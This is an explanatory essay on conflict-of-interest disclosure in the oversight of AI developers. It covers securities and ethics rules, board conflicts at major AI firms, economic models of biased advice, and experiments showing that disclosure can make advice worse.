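# Does conflict-of-interest disclosure protect oversight of AI developers?

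## Conflicts of interest in AI development and what disclosure is meant to do

A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge or advise for others also has a personal stake in the outcome. Such conflicts are common around the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Executives own shares in firms that do business with their employer, directors invest in competitors, officials who shape AI policy hold AI investments, and firms that test models for dangerous behaviour may depend on fees from the models' developers. The usual legal response is disclosure, which means telling an overseer, investors or the public about the stake. An overseer is anyone with power to check a developer, such as a board, a regulator, a legislator, a court or a shareholder.

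Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The theory behind disclosure is that people who know about a conflict will make better decisions, or that people who have to reveal one will behave better. Most of the research on this theory concerns doctors, auditors and financial advisers, and AI developers are a newer case. Whether the theory is right matters a good deal because lawmakers almost always use disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies in business, government, the media and universities include disclosure, and that some consist of nothing else.

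### What counts as a conflict

Medicine has the most detailed account of conflicts of interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a US guide for doctors and medical researchers, distinguishes a person's primary interest, which is their duty (such as a patient's welfare), from secondary interests, such as money, promotion or a favour for a friend. A conflict exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will have undue weight. An AI company's director has a conflict of interest if they must vote on releasing a model and their own fund holds shares in a startup waiting to build on it. The conflict exists before the vote and regardless of its outcome.

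A conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation, not their character, so the common reply "I would never let money sway me" does not show that there is no conflict. The National Academies also explain why policies do not simply investigate motives or judge decisions on their merits. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and trying to do so is intrusive. Many of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Affected people probably find it even harder to assess decisions about AI than most decisions in medicine, since a legislator who is told that a model is safe to release cannot rerun the tests.

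Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and compare than ambition or loyalty, not because it corrupts more. US federal law also limits its rule to financial interests deliberately. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* quotes a court's worry that a wider rule would invite challenges to officials over their "philosophical or ideological leanings". An official's conviction that AI will cure all disease, or that it will kill everyone, is therefore not a conflict of interest in the legal sense. Nor is a safety researcher's dilemma over whether to warn the public about a flaw or keep it from attackers, because the researcher is choosing between two duties and has no private stake in either.

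### The tools, and two terms about ownership

In a typical disclosure, Google's parent, Alphabet, noted in its 2023 proxy statement (the document a listed company sends to shareholders before they vote) that its venture arm and the investment firm Kleiner Perkins had both invested in the medical-imaging company Viz.ai. Alphabet disclosed this because John Doerr, who chaired Kleiner Perkins, also sat on Alphabet's board, as Meyer (2023) reported in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, and Doerr kept both positions.

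Recusal goes further by taking the person out of a decision in which they have a stake. Adam D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board while running Quora, which has a product that gives users access to OpenAI's chatbot and others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said D'Angelo recused himself "when appropriate". Divestment means selling or giving up the stake. Axios (2025) reported from a White House memo that David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, was divesting holdings in AI companies such as xAI and Meta. A waiver officially permits someone to take part in a matter despite a stake. Sacks also received waivers, and Michigan Public (2025) found that he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

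For US officials, these tools are based on a criminal statute. An executive-branch employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their own financial interests, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). The President and Vice President are exempt. The Office's *Resolving Conflicts of Interest* states that agencies generally consider a waiver only when neither recusal nor divestment is a reasonable option, such as when no colleague can take over the work. The statute does not cover the executives and directors of a private AI company, whose main duties are to disclose conflicts and follow the board's decisions.

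A beneficial owner is the person or entity that controls or profits from shares, whoever's name is on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares to the public, counts as a beneficial owner anyone who directly or indirectly shares the power to vote or sell the shares, as its guide *Schedules 13D and 13G* explains. If a foreign fund buys into an AI developer through a shell company and decides how the shell company votes, the fund is a beneficial owner of that stake.

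A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and its own executives, directors, large owners or their other businesses. An investment by OpenAI in Helion, a fusion company that Altman had backed with his own money, would be one. The federal rule *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* (eCFR) requires companies that report to the SEC to describe any such deal above $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons also include the parents, siblings and in-laws of executives, directors and large owners, and anyone who shares their household other than a tenant or employee. The company must also describe its policy for reviewing these deals and identify any that were not reviewed.

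### Who has a stake and who checks

| Who has the stake | What it may consist of | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | Shares in suppliers, customers or competitors of the developer | The board; shareholders, courts and legislators behind it |
| Investors | Money in several competing developers, or in a developer and its suppliers | Boards and securities regulators |
| Government advisers | Holdings that rise or fall with AI policy | Agency ethics officials; Congress |
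| Evaluators whom developers pay | Fees, and the hope of further work | Whoever relies on the results, including regulators and the public |

This table lists advisers and evaluators as people to check, but they also do part of the checking. Their closest older parallel is the auditor. Loewenstein and colleagues cite the accounting firms that audited Enron and WorldCom while selling those companies lucrative consulting, which an unfavourable audit could have put at risk. They also cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers issued the bonds being rated and could dismiss the agencies.

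Disclosure rules can leave out conflicts of interest on company boards. In 2023 Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board after co-founding Inflection AI, whose assistant competed with Microsoft's. Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his venture firm held stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, which all competed with Meta in AI. Meyer notes that neither arrangement was illegal, since the antitrust ban on shared directors did not apply where one of the two companies was a private startup. The companies also did not have to mention the rivalry in their proxy statements, because the SEC's rules cover transactions with a director's other business but not competition with it.

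Investors have become more important as overseers because the developers are turning to the stock market. Anthropic filed on June 1, 2026, to go public, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). Many of the eventual shareholders will not have chosen to invest in these companies. Officials have warned that self-dealing at OpenAI could hurt state pension funds and savers whose index funds would buy the shares automatically (The Decoder, *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*).

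Legislators and courts mostly get involved later, and from outside. *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, announced that she was leading members of Congress in an inquiry into whether Sacks had overstayed the 130-day limit on his type of appointment. Courts can compel the release of facts that no filing contained. A lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit origins, for example, revealed that its president, Greg Brockman, had stakes in two startups that Altman backed. The House Oversight Committee (2026) then cited those stakes in a letter demanding OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

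### Three ways disclosure could help

Disclosure may *inform* the recipient, meaning the person who gets the advice together with the disclosure. The recipient learns of the stake and adjusts away from the advice, and the size of that adjustment is the discount. Suppose a testing firm that wants more work from a developer reports that a model's safeguards fail in 2 of every 100 attacks, where an impartial tester would have reported 6. A regulator who knows about the fees can guess that the number is too low, but not by how much. If the regulator corrects it to 4, disclosure has halved the error. If the firm expects the correction and reports 0, the same correction brings the regulator only to 2, the figure they would have accepted without disclosure. Informing the recipient therefore helps only if disclosure increases the discount by more than it increases the bias. Loewenstein and colleagues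 add that a sensible discount requires some model of how a conflict changes advice, and that people without one may ignore the disclosure.

Disclosure may also deter conflicts of interest. Advisers who expect readers to discount their advice, or who expect to be embarrassed, have a reason to drop the stake or give less biased advice. This doesn't require any skill from readers, as long as the adviser believes someone will read the disclosure. Research on health and safety warnings, cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, offers some support. It generally found that any benefits came more often from changes among those who had to disclose than from changes among readers. It is hard to tell from a single case whether disclosure had this effect. Hoffman left the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. His departure ended a conflict,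 but nothing in Meyer's account suggests that a disclosure rule prompted it.

Disclosure may also trigger action by someone with power. The US executive branch works this way, at least on paper. An employee files a report of assets, debts, income and outside agreements, including those of a spouse and dependent children. An agency ethics official must review it within 60 days and, if there is a conflict, can negotiate a remedy: recusal, divestment, a waiver, a blind trust (in which an independent trustee manages the assets without the owner's knowledge) or resignation. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* (2023) describes the steps. The report lets an official find and deal with the conflict, so nobody in this process has to discount any advice.

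Corporate boards handle conflicts of interest more loosely. A director discloses the conflict, and the board discusses it. The governance scholar Douglas Chia told Meyer that the director usually stays on the board and leaves the room when the matter comes up. Shareholders could vote the director out, but Chia calls that "very rare". When Meta bought the virtual-reality company Within, it told shareholders that its director Andreessen had an interest through his venture firm and that this did not affect his independence. Meta did not say whether he had recused himself.

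Evidence about one of these routes does not establish whether another works. An experiment in which volunteers fail to discount a conflicted adviser's tip does not show whether an ethics official will order a sale of shares. Likewise, a record of prompt recusals would not show that readers of a paid evaluator's report know how much to discount it. One route can also make another unnecessary, since readers do not need to discount someone's advice for a stake that person has already sold.

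### Who gets to read it

Which of these routes is available depends a good deal on who receives the disclosure. Board members can act on it at once, but outsiders have to trust them to be diligent. After Altman's brief removal in 2023, OpenAI's new board reportedly set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest among directors and officers, but the company disclosed no details, according to the House Oversight Committee.

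A confidential filing discloses information to the regulator but not to the public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially submitted its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, in June 2026. At that stage the SEC's staff could read it, but future shareholders could not. Most federal ethics filings stay confidential permanently. The Congressional Research Service gives 342,892 confidential filers and 29,141 public ones for 2021, or about twelve to one. Confidentiality doesn't harm the trigger route if the official who reads the form is diligent, but it stops anyone else from learning what the form discloses. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published, the writers objected that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not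 available, so the public could not verify the factual claims in his waiver.

Published disclosures are available to everyone, including journalists, rivals and litigants, most of whom have no power to order anything. Disclosures can inform people and cause embarrassment, but whether they lead to action depends on someone with authority responding to them.

Disclosure of interests is separate from safety reporting, though people often call both "transparency". A safety report covers the tests a developer ran on a model, what went wrong and what safeguards exist, while a disclosure of interests covers the people involved. A company could therefore publish an exemplary safety protocol without revealing who would profit from releasing the model early. New York's RAISE Act contains both kinds of requirement. It requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, as the law firm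 Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) puts those duties in different sections from the ownership filing. Under the Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), that filing must list the larger beneficial owners of privately held developers from January 2027.

### Three views

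One view is that disclosure protects oversight because overseers who know about a stake can allow for it or act on it, and people who expect scrutiny behave better. Another is that disclosure can backfire because recipients discount the advice too little or feel awkward about refusing it, while advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate. A third is that the conflict itself must be removed through structural remedies such as divestment, recusal or independent payment of auditors, since disclosure leaves the incentive in place. These views overlap. Loewenstein and colleagues, whose experiments are central to the case that disclosure backfires, call disclosure "inherently desirable" and worry chiefly that it will displace efforts to eliminate conflicts.

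The views differ on a few questions of fact: whether recipients can correct for a stake once they know of it, whether having to disclose makes conflicted people more or less careful, and whether the information reaches anyone able and willing to use it. Following the third view could also deprive boards of expertise. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer whom Meyer quotes, says that companies often invite conflicted directors because they know the industry well. Nell Minow, a corporate-governance adviser, doubts that recusal can make such appointments workable, because AI now affects every part of these companies' operations and strategy, and a director who left the room whenever it came up would miss most of the board's work.

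## The case that disclosure protects decision-makers

The classic argument for disclosing conflicts of interest concerns investment bankers, who sold stocks and bonds to the American public in the early twentieth century. Small investors relied on them to judge which securities were sound. In 1913 Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, objected in *Other People's Money* that bankers earned larger commissions on weaker securities, so they had the most to gain from persuading customers to buy the riskiest ones. He popularised the saying that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants".

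One of his stories would apply to a paid evaluator today. A banker explained that his syndicate had given $10,000 of stock to the president of a leading local bank "to teach him not to shrug his shoulders". Customers might ask the president about the company, and if he shrugged they might not buy.

Brandeis wanted the law to require every circular, prospectus and advertisement to state in large type what the bankers earned and who shared in it, much as the food laws made manufacturers list ingredients. He did not want it to fix bankers' profits or stop investors from making bad bargains. He expected disclosure to make investors more careful, and bankers to charge less because investors would refuse to pay excessive commissions. His evidence that bankers would charge less was thin. In London that spring the public had taken only about 10 percent of nine new issues worth some $136 million,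 and a newspaper attributed this to resentment of underwriters' commissions. Brandeis acknowledged that money was also tight at the time.

Brandeis defended a demanding kind of disclosure and never proposed to rely on it alone. An earlier British disclosure law had largely failed, in his view partly because companies filed their statements only with an official and partly because investors could waive the requirement. So he insisted that the facts reach investors directly and that nobody be able to waive the requirement. He also wanted companies to do without a banker wherever they could.

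### From bankers to AI developers

After the crash of 1929, Congress built US securities law largely on this idea. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling shares to the public to disclose, among other things, what they paid their underwriters. The SEC, created a year later, can punish a company for hiding a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important), but it cannot block an offering merely because the shares are a poor investment.

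*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this system to AI developers. It mainly seeks disclosure of AI risks and incidents, but the exemptions it criticizes also let companies avoid reporting personal stakes. Until 2012, a company with 500 shareholders of record generally had to start reporting publicly. Congress then raised the threshold to 2,000 (or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors) and stopped counting employees paid in stock. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as a single shareholder. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore raise billions of dollars without reporting publicly. The stock market listings that both companies began preparing in 2026 would require them to report. Other proposals address personal stakes directly, including the House Oversight Committee's demand for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest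 policies and New York's new ownership filing.

Strauss and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that disclosure has to be compulsory. Since 2023 listed companies have had to report material cyberattacks within four business days, and the reports have become faster and easier to compare. Companies also appear to devote more resources to cybersecurity, although Strauss and colleagues give part of the credit to strong enforcement. No such rule exists for AI incidents, so companies decide for themselves what AI news is important enough to report. The researchers collected 7,856 AI-related announcements that US-listed companies had filed with the SEC between November 2022 and September 2025, and almost all concerned commercial ventures. Executives are unlikely to be more forthcoming about their own investments.

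### Why disclosure appeals

Disclosure is less disruptive than divestment or recusal. When Strauss and colleagues discuss a proposal from the Long Term Stock Exchange, they note in a six-word parenthesis that O'Reilly is an investor in the exchange. Readers can judge the discussion with that in mind, and O'Reilly keeps both the investment and the authorship. Divestment would have required O'Reilly to sell the investment, and recusal would have removed one of the paper's lead authors.

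Disclosure also lets the recipient decide whether to use a conflicted evaluator's report. A regulator may reasonably decide that the report is still the best one available. Excluding everyone with a stake would deprive overseers of expertise, just as it would deprive company boards.

Perhaps the best argument for disclosure is that most other remedies depend on it. A board cannot ask a director to leave the room over a stake it doesn't know about. Even someone who thinks disclosure alone is worthless should want it for this reason. The experiments in which people discount conflicted advice poorly, such as the coin-jar studies described in a later section, do not refute this argument.

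Disclosure can bias people against truthful advice from an expert with a financial tie to an industry, an objection that Kartal and Tremewan (2018) describe. But secrecy doesn't remove suspicion. If an overseer knows that some evaluators have stakes but not which ones, the sensible response is to discount all of them a little, including those with no stake.

### What a rational recipient can do with a known bias

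Loewenstein and colleagues, who doubt that disclosure works well in practice, accept that it would probably be effective if advisers and recipients were perfectly rational and informed. They cite the Crawford–Sobel model, the standard economic model of biased advice, which was introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The model supports the case for disclosure less than one might expect.

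Suppose a regulator must decide how widely a developer may release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (to everyone). The right answer depends on how good the safeguards are, which only an evaluator knows. Before the evaluator reports, every answer between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The regulator's loss is the square of the gap between the decision and the right answer. The evaluator has a stake in the developer and wants the decision to be higher than the right answer by a fixed amount, b. Both of them know b, so the conflict of interest is already fully disclosed. The regulator cannot check the evaluator's report, and the evaluator faces no penalty for lying.

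The regulator can't correct for the bias b by subtracting it from the evaluator's number, because an evaluator who expects this will add 2b, a regulator who expects that will subtract 2b, and so on. Exact numbers never become believable, but vague statements can, because moving from "weak safeguards" to "strong safeguards" would change the decision so much that the evaluator would often overshoot even their own preferred outcome. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the evaluator reveals only which of several intervals contains the right answer.

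Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the algebra for this version of the model. An evaluator whose information falls on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the decisions that follow from naming either one. This makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The regulator chooses the midpoint of the interval the evaluator names, and the expected loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

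If b is 0.05, the condition allows three intervals (2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6) but not four (1.2). If b is 0.2, it allows at most two. The table gives the best equilibrium in each case.

| Bias (b) | What the evaluator can credibly reveal | The regulator's decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact answer | The right answer | 0 |
| 0.05 | Whether it is in 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47 or 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 0.016 |
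| 0.2 | Whether it is in 0–0.1 or 0.1–1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The last row also shows the result with no advice. Advice from the mildly biased evaluator therefore removes about 81 percent of the loss, and advice from the strongly biased one about 27 percent. A regulator who knows b knows how much to trust each evaluator and makes decisions that are right on average. But knowing b does not reveal the information the evaluator withholds. At a bias of 0.2, a model whose safeguards justify a release of 0.2 gets the same decision as one whose safeguards justify 0.95. Reducing the bias from 0.2 to 0.05 would cut the loss by about three quarters, which further disclosure could not do.

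The intervals are also uneven, with bad news more precise than good news, because an evaluator who wants a wide release is believable when recommending a narrow one. An overseer should therefore learn more from a paid evaluator's reports of failures than from its reports of passes.

These figures describe the best case, since there is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the evaluator says. They also assume that the regulator can only listen and then decide. Jain and Roy consider a recipient who can commit to a rule in advance. The regulator might promise to follow any recommendation up to a cap of 1 − b and to go no higher. An evaluator with a bias of 0.2 would then recommend what they want, up to 0.8, and the expected loss would be b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029. That is less than half the loss from listening alone. Setting the cap requires knowing b, so disclosure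 helps the regulator decide how much discretion to give the evaluator. Jain and Roy find that under such a rule, learning that a conflict is large is most valuable, because it shows the regulator when to take discretion away.

Real advisers may also be more candid than the model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in laboratory versions of this game often reveal more than they would in the best equilibrium. The researchers gave the evaluator's role to eight language models, with biases of up to 0.12. Most of the time, the models stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 82 percent of the available information, compared with the 18 percent the theory predicted. A recipient who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the true number almost exactly.

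This result is encouraging for disclosure, with two reservations. First, the "recipient" in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the models' messages, so the information was recoverable, but a person might not have recovered it. Second, several of the models could state the theory's intervals when the prompt gave the number of intervals. These models had some of the skill needed to be strategically vague, and a human evaluator with fees at stake has a reason to acquire that skill.

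### When rational recipients are better off not knowing

*When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Madarasz and Li, 2008) poses a more serious challenge from within the same theory. It compares an expert whose bias the recipient knows with one whose bias is hidden, and finds that in many cases both the expert and the recipient do better when the bias is hidden. Nobody in the model is naive or embarrassed, so the result does not depend on psychological effects.

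In a small example, half of all evaluators want a decision 0.2 higher than the right answer, half want one 0.2 lower, and the regulator cannot tell which kind is making the recommendation. The regulator accepts any recommendation between 0.2 and 0.8. A recommendation of 0.6 is then equally likely to come from an evaluator who knows that the right answer is 0.4 and from one who knows that it is 0.8, so the regulator's best estimate is also 0.6. Since evaluators get the decision they want, they have no reason to exaggerate. Those who want a decision outside the range recommend the nearer end of it. The expected loss is about 0.029, as with the cap, but without any binding promise. If the regulator learns which way the evaluator leans, this no longer works and the loss rises to 0.061.

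In an earlier paper, *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, Ming Li had gone further, concluding that disclosing an expert's bias never benefits either side when the expert might lean either way. According to the 2008 paper, disclosure can hurt communication even when the direction of the bias is known. If experts differ in how biased they are, the more biased ones can communicate more precisely when recipients can't tell them apart from the others. Once disclosure reveals that an expert's bias is 0.25 or more, a rational recipient ignores them completely.

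Onuchic (2021), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, found a different mechanism. If a seller earns more on some products than on others and customers don't know which, the seller wants to steer them towards the profitable ones. To do this, the seller must reveal some real information, including bad news about the less profitable products. Making the seller's profits public removes this motive, so the seller may investigate and reveal less. An evaluator might similarly run fewer tests if it had less to gain from reporting them selectively.

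### How defenders answer

The example above depends on the regulator not knowing which way the evaluator leans, but overseers of AI developers can usually guess. A testing firm that wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to be lenient, and an official with shares in AI companies has a reason to oppose rules that would lower their value. When the direction is obvious, hiding the stake conceals only its size, which weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't eliminate it. The direction is harder to predict for a director whose fund holds shares in a developer, a competitor and a supplier, because the director could lean any of several ways on a given vote.

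Defenders can also object to the assumption that experts can lie without being caught. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) instead assumes that an expert can stay silent but cannot lie. Disclosure then helps the recipient if the expert always knows the answer. A recipient who knows that the expert leans towards a favourable answer treats silence as a sign of bad news, which pushes the expert to speak. Disclosure still does harm if the bias is small and the expert often has no information, because the recipient mistakes honest ignorance for concealment. For AI oversight, this suggests that disclosure of interests will work better when the overseer can also inspect test records and see which tests an evaluator ran. Onuchic similarly finds that when advisers cannot commit in advance to a policy on what they will reveal, making their motives public always leads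 them to reveal more of what they know, though they may choose to learn less.

*Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) examines when experts would voluntarily and truthfully disclose their bias before giving advice. A single expert never does so in any equilibrium where the advice matters, because at least one type of expert gains by posing as the other. Two experts competing for the job sometimes do, and the recipient can end up better off than if both had kept quiet. An overseer who depends on a single evaluator therefore has little reason to expect that evaluator to disclose bias voluntarily. Where several compete, asking each about their interests before hiring one may accomplish more.

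*Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of named experts who care about their reputation for competence. An auditor can keep the panel's conflicts secret, publish each expert's conflict, or publish only how many experts lean each way, once all the reports are in. In this model, the count is exactly as informative as the full list for judging the question before the panel, and it gives experts a stronger reason to follow evidence against their own interest. Naming the conflicted experts gives them an excuse, because observers attribute a report that suits an expert's interest to the known conflict rather than to incompetence. In large panels where hardly anyone dissents, the gain in reputation from following evidence against one's interest is four times as large under secrecy as under naming, and five times as large under the published count.

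An agency that convened experts on the risks of a new model could try this, but it would work only if someone eventually established who was right and outsiders could not work out the conflicts for themselves. The second condition would often not be met in AI, because journalists already track the investments of prominent figures.

All of these models treat the expert's stake as fixed, which may matter more than any of their particular assumptions. The expert cannot sell shares to avoid reporting them, and in the disclosure models no official reads the report and orders a recusal. Whether people avoid conflicts they would have to disclose is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

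### Evidence from rules on self-dealing

The broadest evidence for disclosure comes from company law. For *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), Djankov, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked lawyers in 72 countries how their law would treat the same imaginary deal. Mr James controls a listed company and owns most of a private one. He wants the listed company to buy trucks from the private company on terms that would enrich him at the other shareholders' expense. OpenAI's business with companies in which Sam Altman has invested raises a similar worry, although Altman, unlike Mr James, does not have a controlling stake.

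The four economists built an index from the answers. A country scored higher if shareholders with no stake in the deal had to approve it, if Mr James and the company had to disclose the details beforehand, and if someone independent had to review them. It also scored higher if the company had to report the deal afterwards, and if a small shareholder could easily obtain evidence and sue. Countries with higher scores tended to have larger stock markets relative to their economies, even after the researchers adjusted for national income. A separate measure of fines and prison terms had no such relationship with market size. This fits Brandeis's view that people will invest more readily when they can see what insiders take, and that informed investors can do much of the policing.

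This finding is still a correlation across countries. Countries whose legal systems descend from English common law scored higher on average, and they differ from others in many ways that could also affect their stock markets. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with many shareholders has many voters who want protection from insiders.

The larger problem is that the index combines disclosure with independent approval and lawsuits, so the correlation cannot show how much disclosure contributed by itself. In the highest-scoring countries, shareholders who learned of Mr James's stake could reject the deal in a vote that excluded him, or sue him. The economists favoured this combination. A law that made an AI developer report a deal with its chief executive's other company, but gave nobody else a vote or a workable way to sue, would copy only one part of what the index measures.

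## The case that disclosure can make advice worse

Many recipients of conflicted advice, unlike the shareholders in those countries, have no vote and can only decide how much to trust the advice. In several experiments, people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest made worse decisions than people who did not, partly because the advice itself was worse.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

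In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked 147 students, acting as either estimators or advisers, to judge how much money was in six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Advisers could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results.

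One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was more accurate, and this was stated on the form. The other two groups earned more, up to $5.50, the further the guess exceeded the true value, which averaged $18.16 across the six jars. For one of these two groups, the form did not mention the arrangement. For the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was.

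| | Adviser earns more for accurate guesses | Adviser earns more for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser earns more for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of advisers and estimators | 24 and 27 | 22 and 26 | 21 and 27 |
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
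| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The researchers also paid advisers for accurate private estimates of each jar's value, so comparing these with their suggestions shows how much they exaggerated. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values that were on average $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and $7.10 above when it was disclosed. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, while the average distance between suggestion and guess grew by less than $2.50, an increase that was not statistically significant.

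Individual guesses in the disclosed group were further from the truth than in the undisclosed group, although the disclosed group's average was almost exactly right because some guesses were too high and others too low. The accurate average was also partly luck. Students tended to underestimate the jars, and even advisers with no conflict gave estimates that were too low, so exaggerated advice pushed the guesses in the right direction.

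The estimators' loss of earnings and the advisers' gain both narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. To allow for the general underestimation, the researchers then rescored the guesses against the unconflicted advisers' private estimates instead of the true values, and both differences passed the threshold.

### A second test, with houses

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported a better test by the same researchers, which avoided the earlier flaw instead of adjusting for it afterwards. It had 261 participants, and the estimators guessed the sale prices of four Pittsburgh homes, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers had the tax-assessed values and the prices of comparable homes, and their private estimates were reasonably accurate. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser who exaggerated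 wildly risked losing the estimator's trust. Advisers who were required to disclose their conflict of interest had to write the disclosure by hand.

Estimators now correctly discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, moving about $14,000 further from it than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. But the advice itself was about $19,000 higher with disclosure, at $255,000 instead of $236,000. Estimators earned $1.37 a house without disclosure and $0.87 with it, a statistically significant fall of more than a third. Advisers' earnings rose from $2.67 to $2.98, but that increase was not statistically significant.

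In both studies, the researchers announced true values during the later rounds. This did not noticeably help the estimators, although they had little chance to learn in so few rounds. Cain points out that real house buyers get even less feedback, since they rarely find out what the houses they turned down sold for.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Disclosure might make advice worse for two reasons. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers exaggerate more because they expect the recipient to discount their advice. Cain compares this to yelling louder when you expect the audience to cover its ears. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the recipient has been warned. An adviser who adds $4 to an estimate of a jar's value could be doing so for either reason.

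Cain and colleagues examined the two mechanisms in separate studies, which Loewenstein and colleagues summarise. In the study of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group toned theirs down because they expected an informed recipient to dismiss anything that looked inflated. The researchers call this strategic restraint, and it is the response defenders of disclosure hope for. In the study of moral licensing, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. This study measured what people consider acceptable, which may differ from what they would do.

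Strategic exaggeration is a little puzzling on its own because, as Loewenstein and colleagues observe, a purely selfish adviser who could gain by exaggerating more should have done so before disclosure. Something must have been holding the adviser back, perhaps professional conscience, which moral licensing would weaken. If so, appointing a chief executive of good character is not a complete protection, because licensing affects people who have scruples to relax.

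Experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, described below, offer mixed evidence. Advisers could recommend only one of two lotteries, and disclosure did not significantly change how often they recommended the worse one, possibly because a choice between two options leaves no room to exaggerate by degrees. But in the first experiment, advisers who had disclosed their conflict rated their own advice as more honest than conflicted advisers who had not disclosed rated theirs, although it was no better. Among advisers who won a turn at a lottery themselves, 62 percent of those who had disclosed picked the better one, which most of them had just advised someone else against, compared with 33 percent of those who had not disclosed. In a second experiment, this difference was smaller and not significant.

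The broader psychological claim that people who have just behaved well allow themselves to behave worse is also unsettled, and many online studies have failed to reproduce it. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) pools earlier studies to examine whether the effect depends on other people watching. This matters for conflicts of interest because a disclosure always has an audience.

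### Why recipients discount too little

Estimators in the house study knew which way their advisers leaned, but their estimates were still too high. A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just considered. People adjust away from the number but usually stop too soon.

A number can influence people's estimates even when it has nothing to do with the question. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then considered whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and guessed when it happened. The correct answer was 451, but their phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses.

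Warning people that a suggestion is biased may not stop it from influencing them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, with cash prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was either 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. The researchers told one group that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and another that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. A third group learned that the numbers were random, and a fourth read a vague caution like those that financial firms print on their documents. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings had no significant effect.

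The same thing happens when large sums are at stake and everyone knows the number comes from an interested party. In a mock-trial study that Cain cites, some jurors heard a plaintiff ask for $15 million to $50 million in damages, and others heard a request for $50 million to $150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, even though the judge had told the jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

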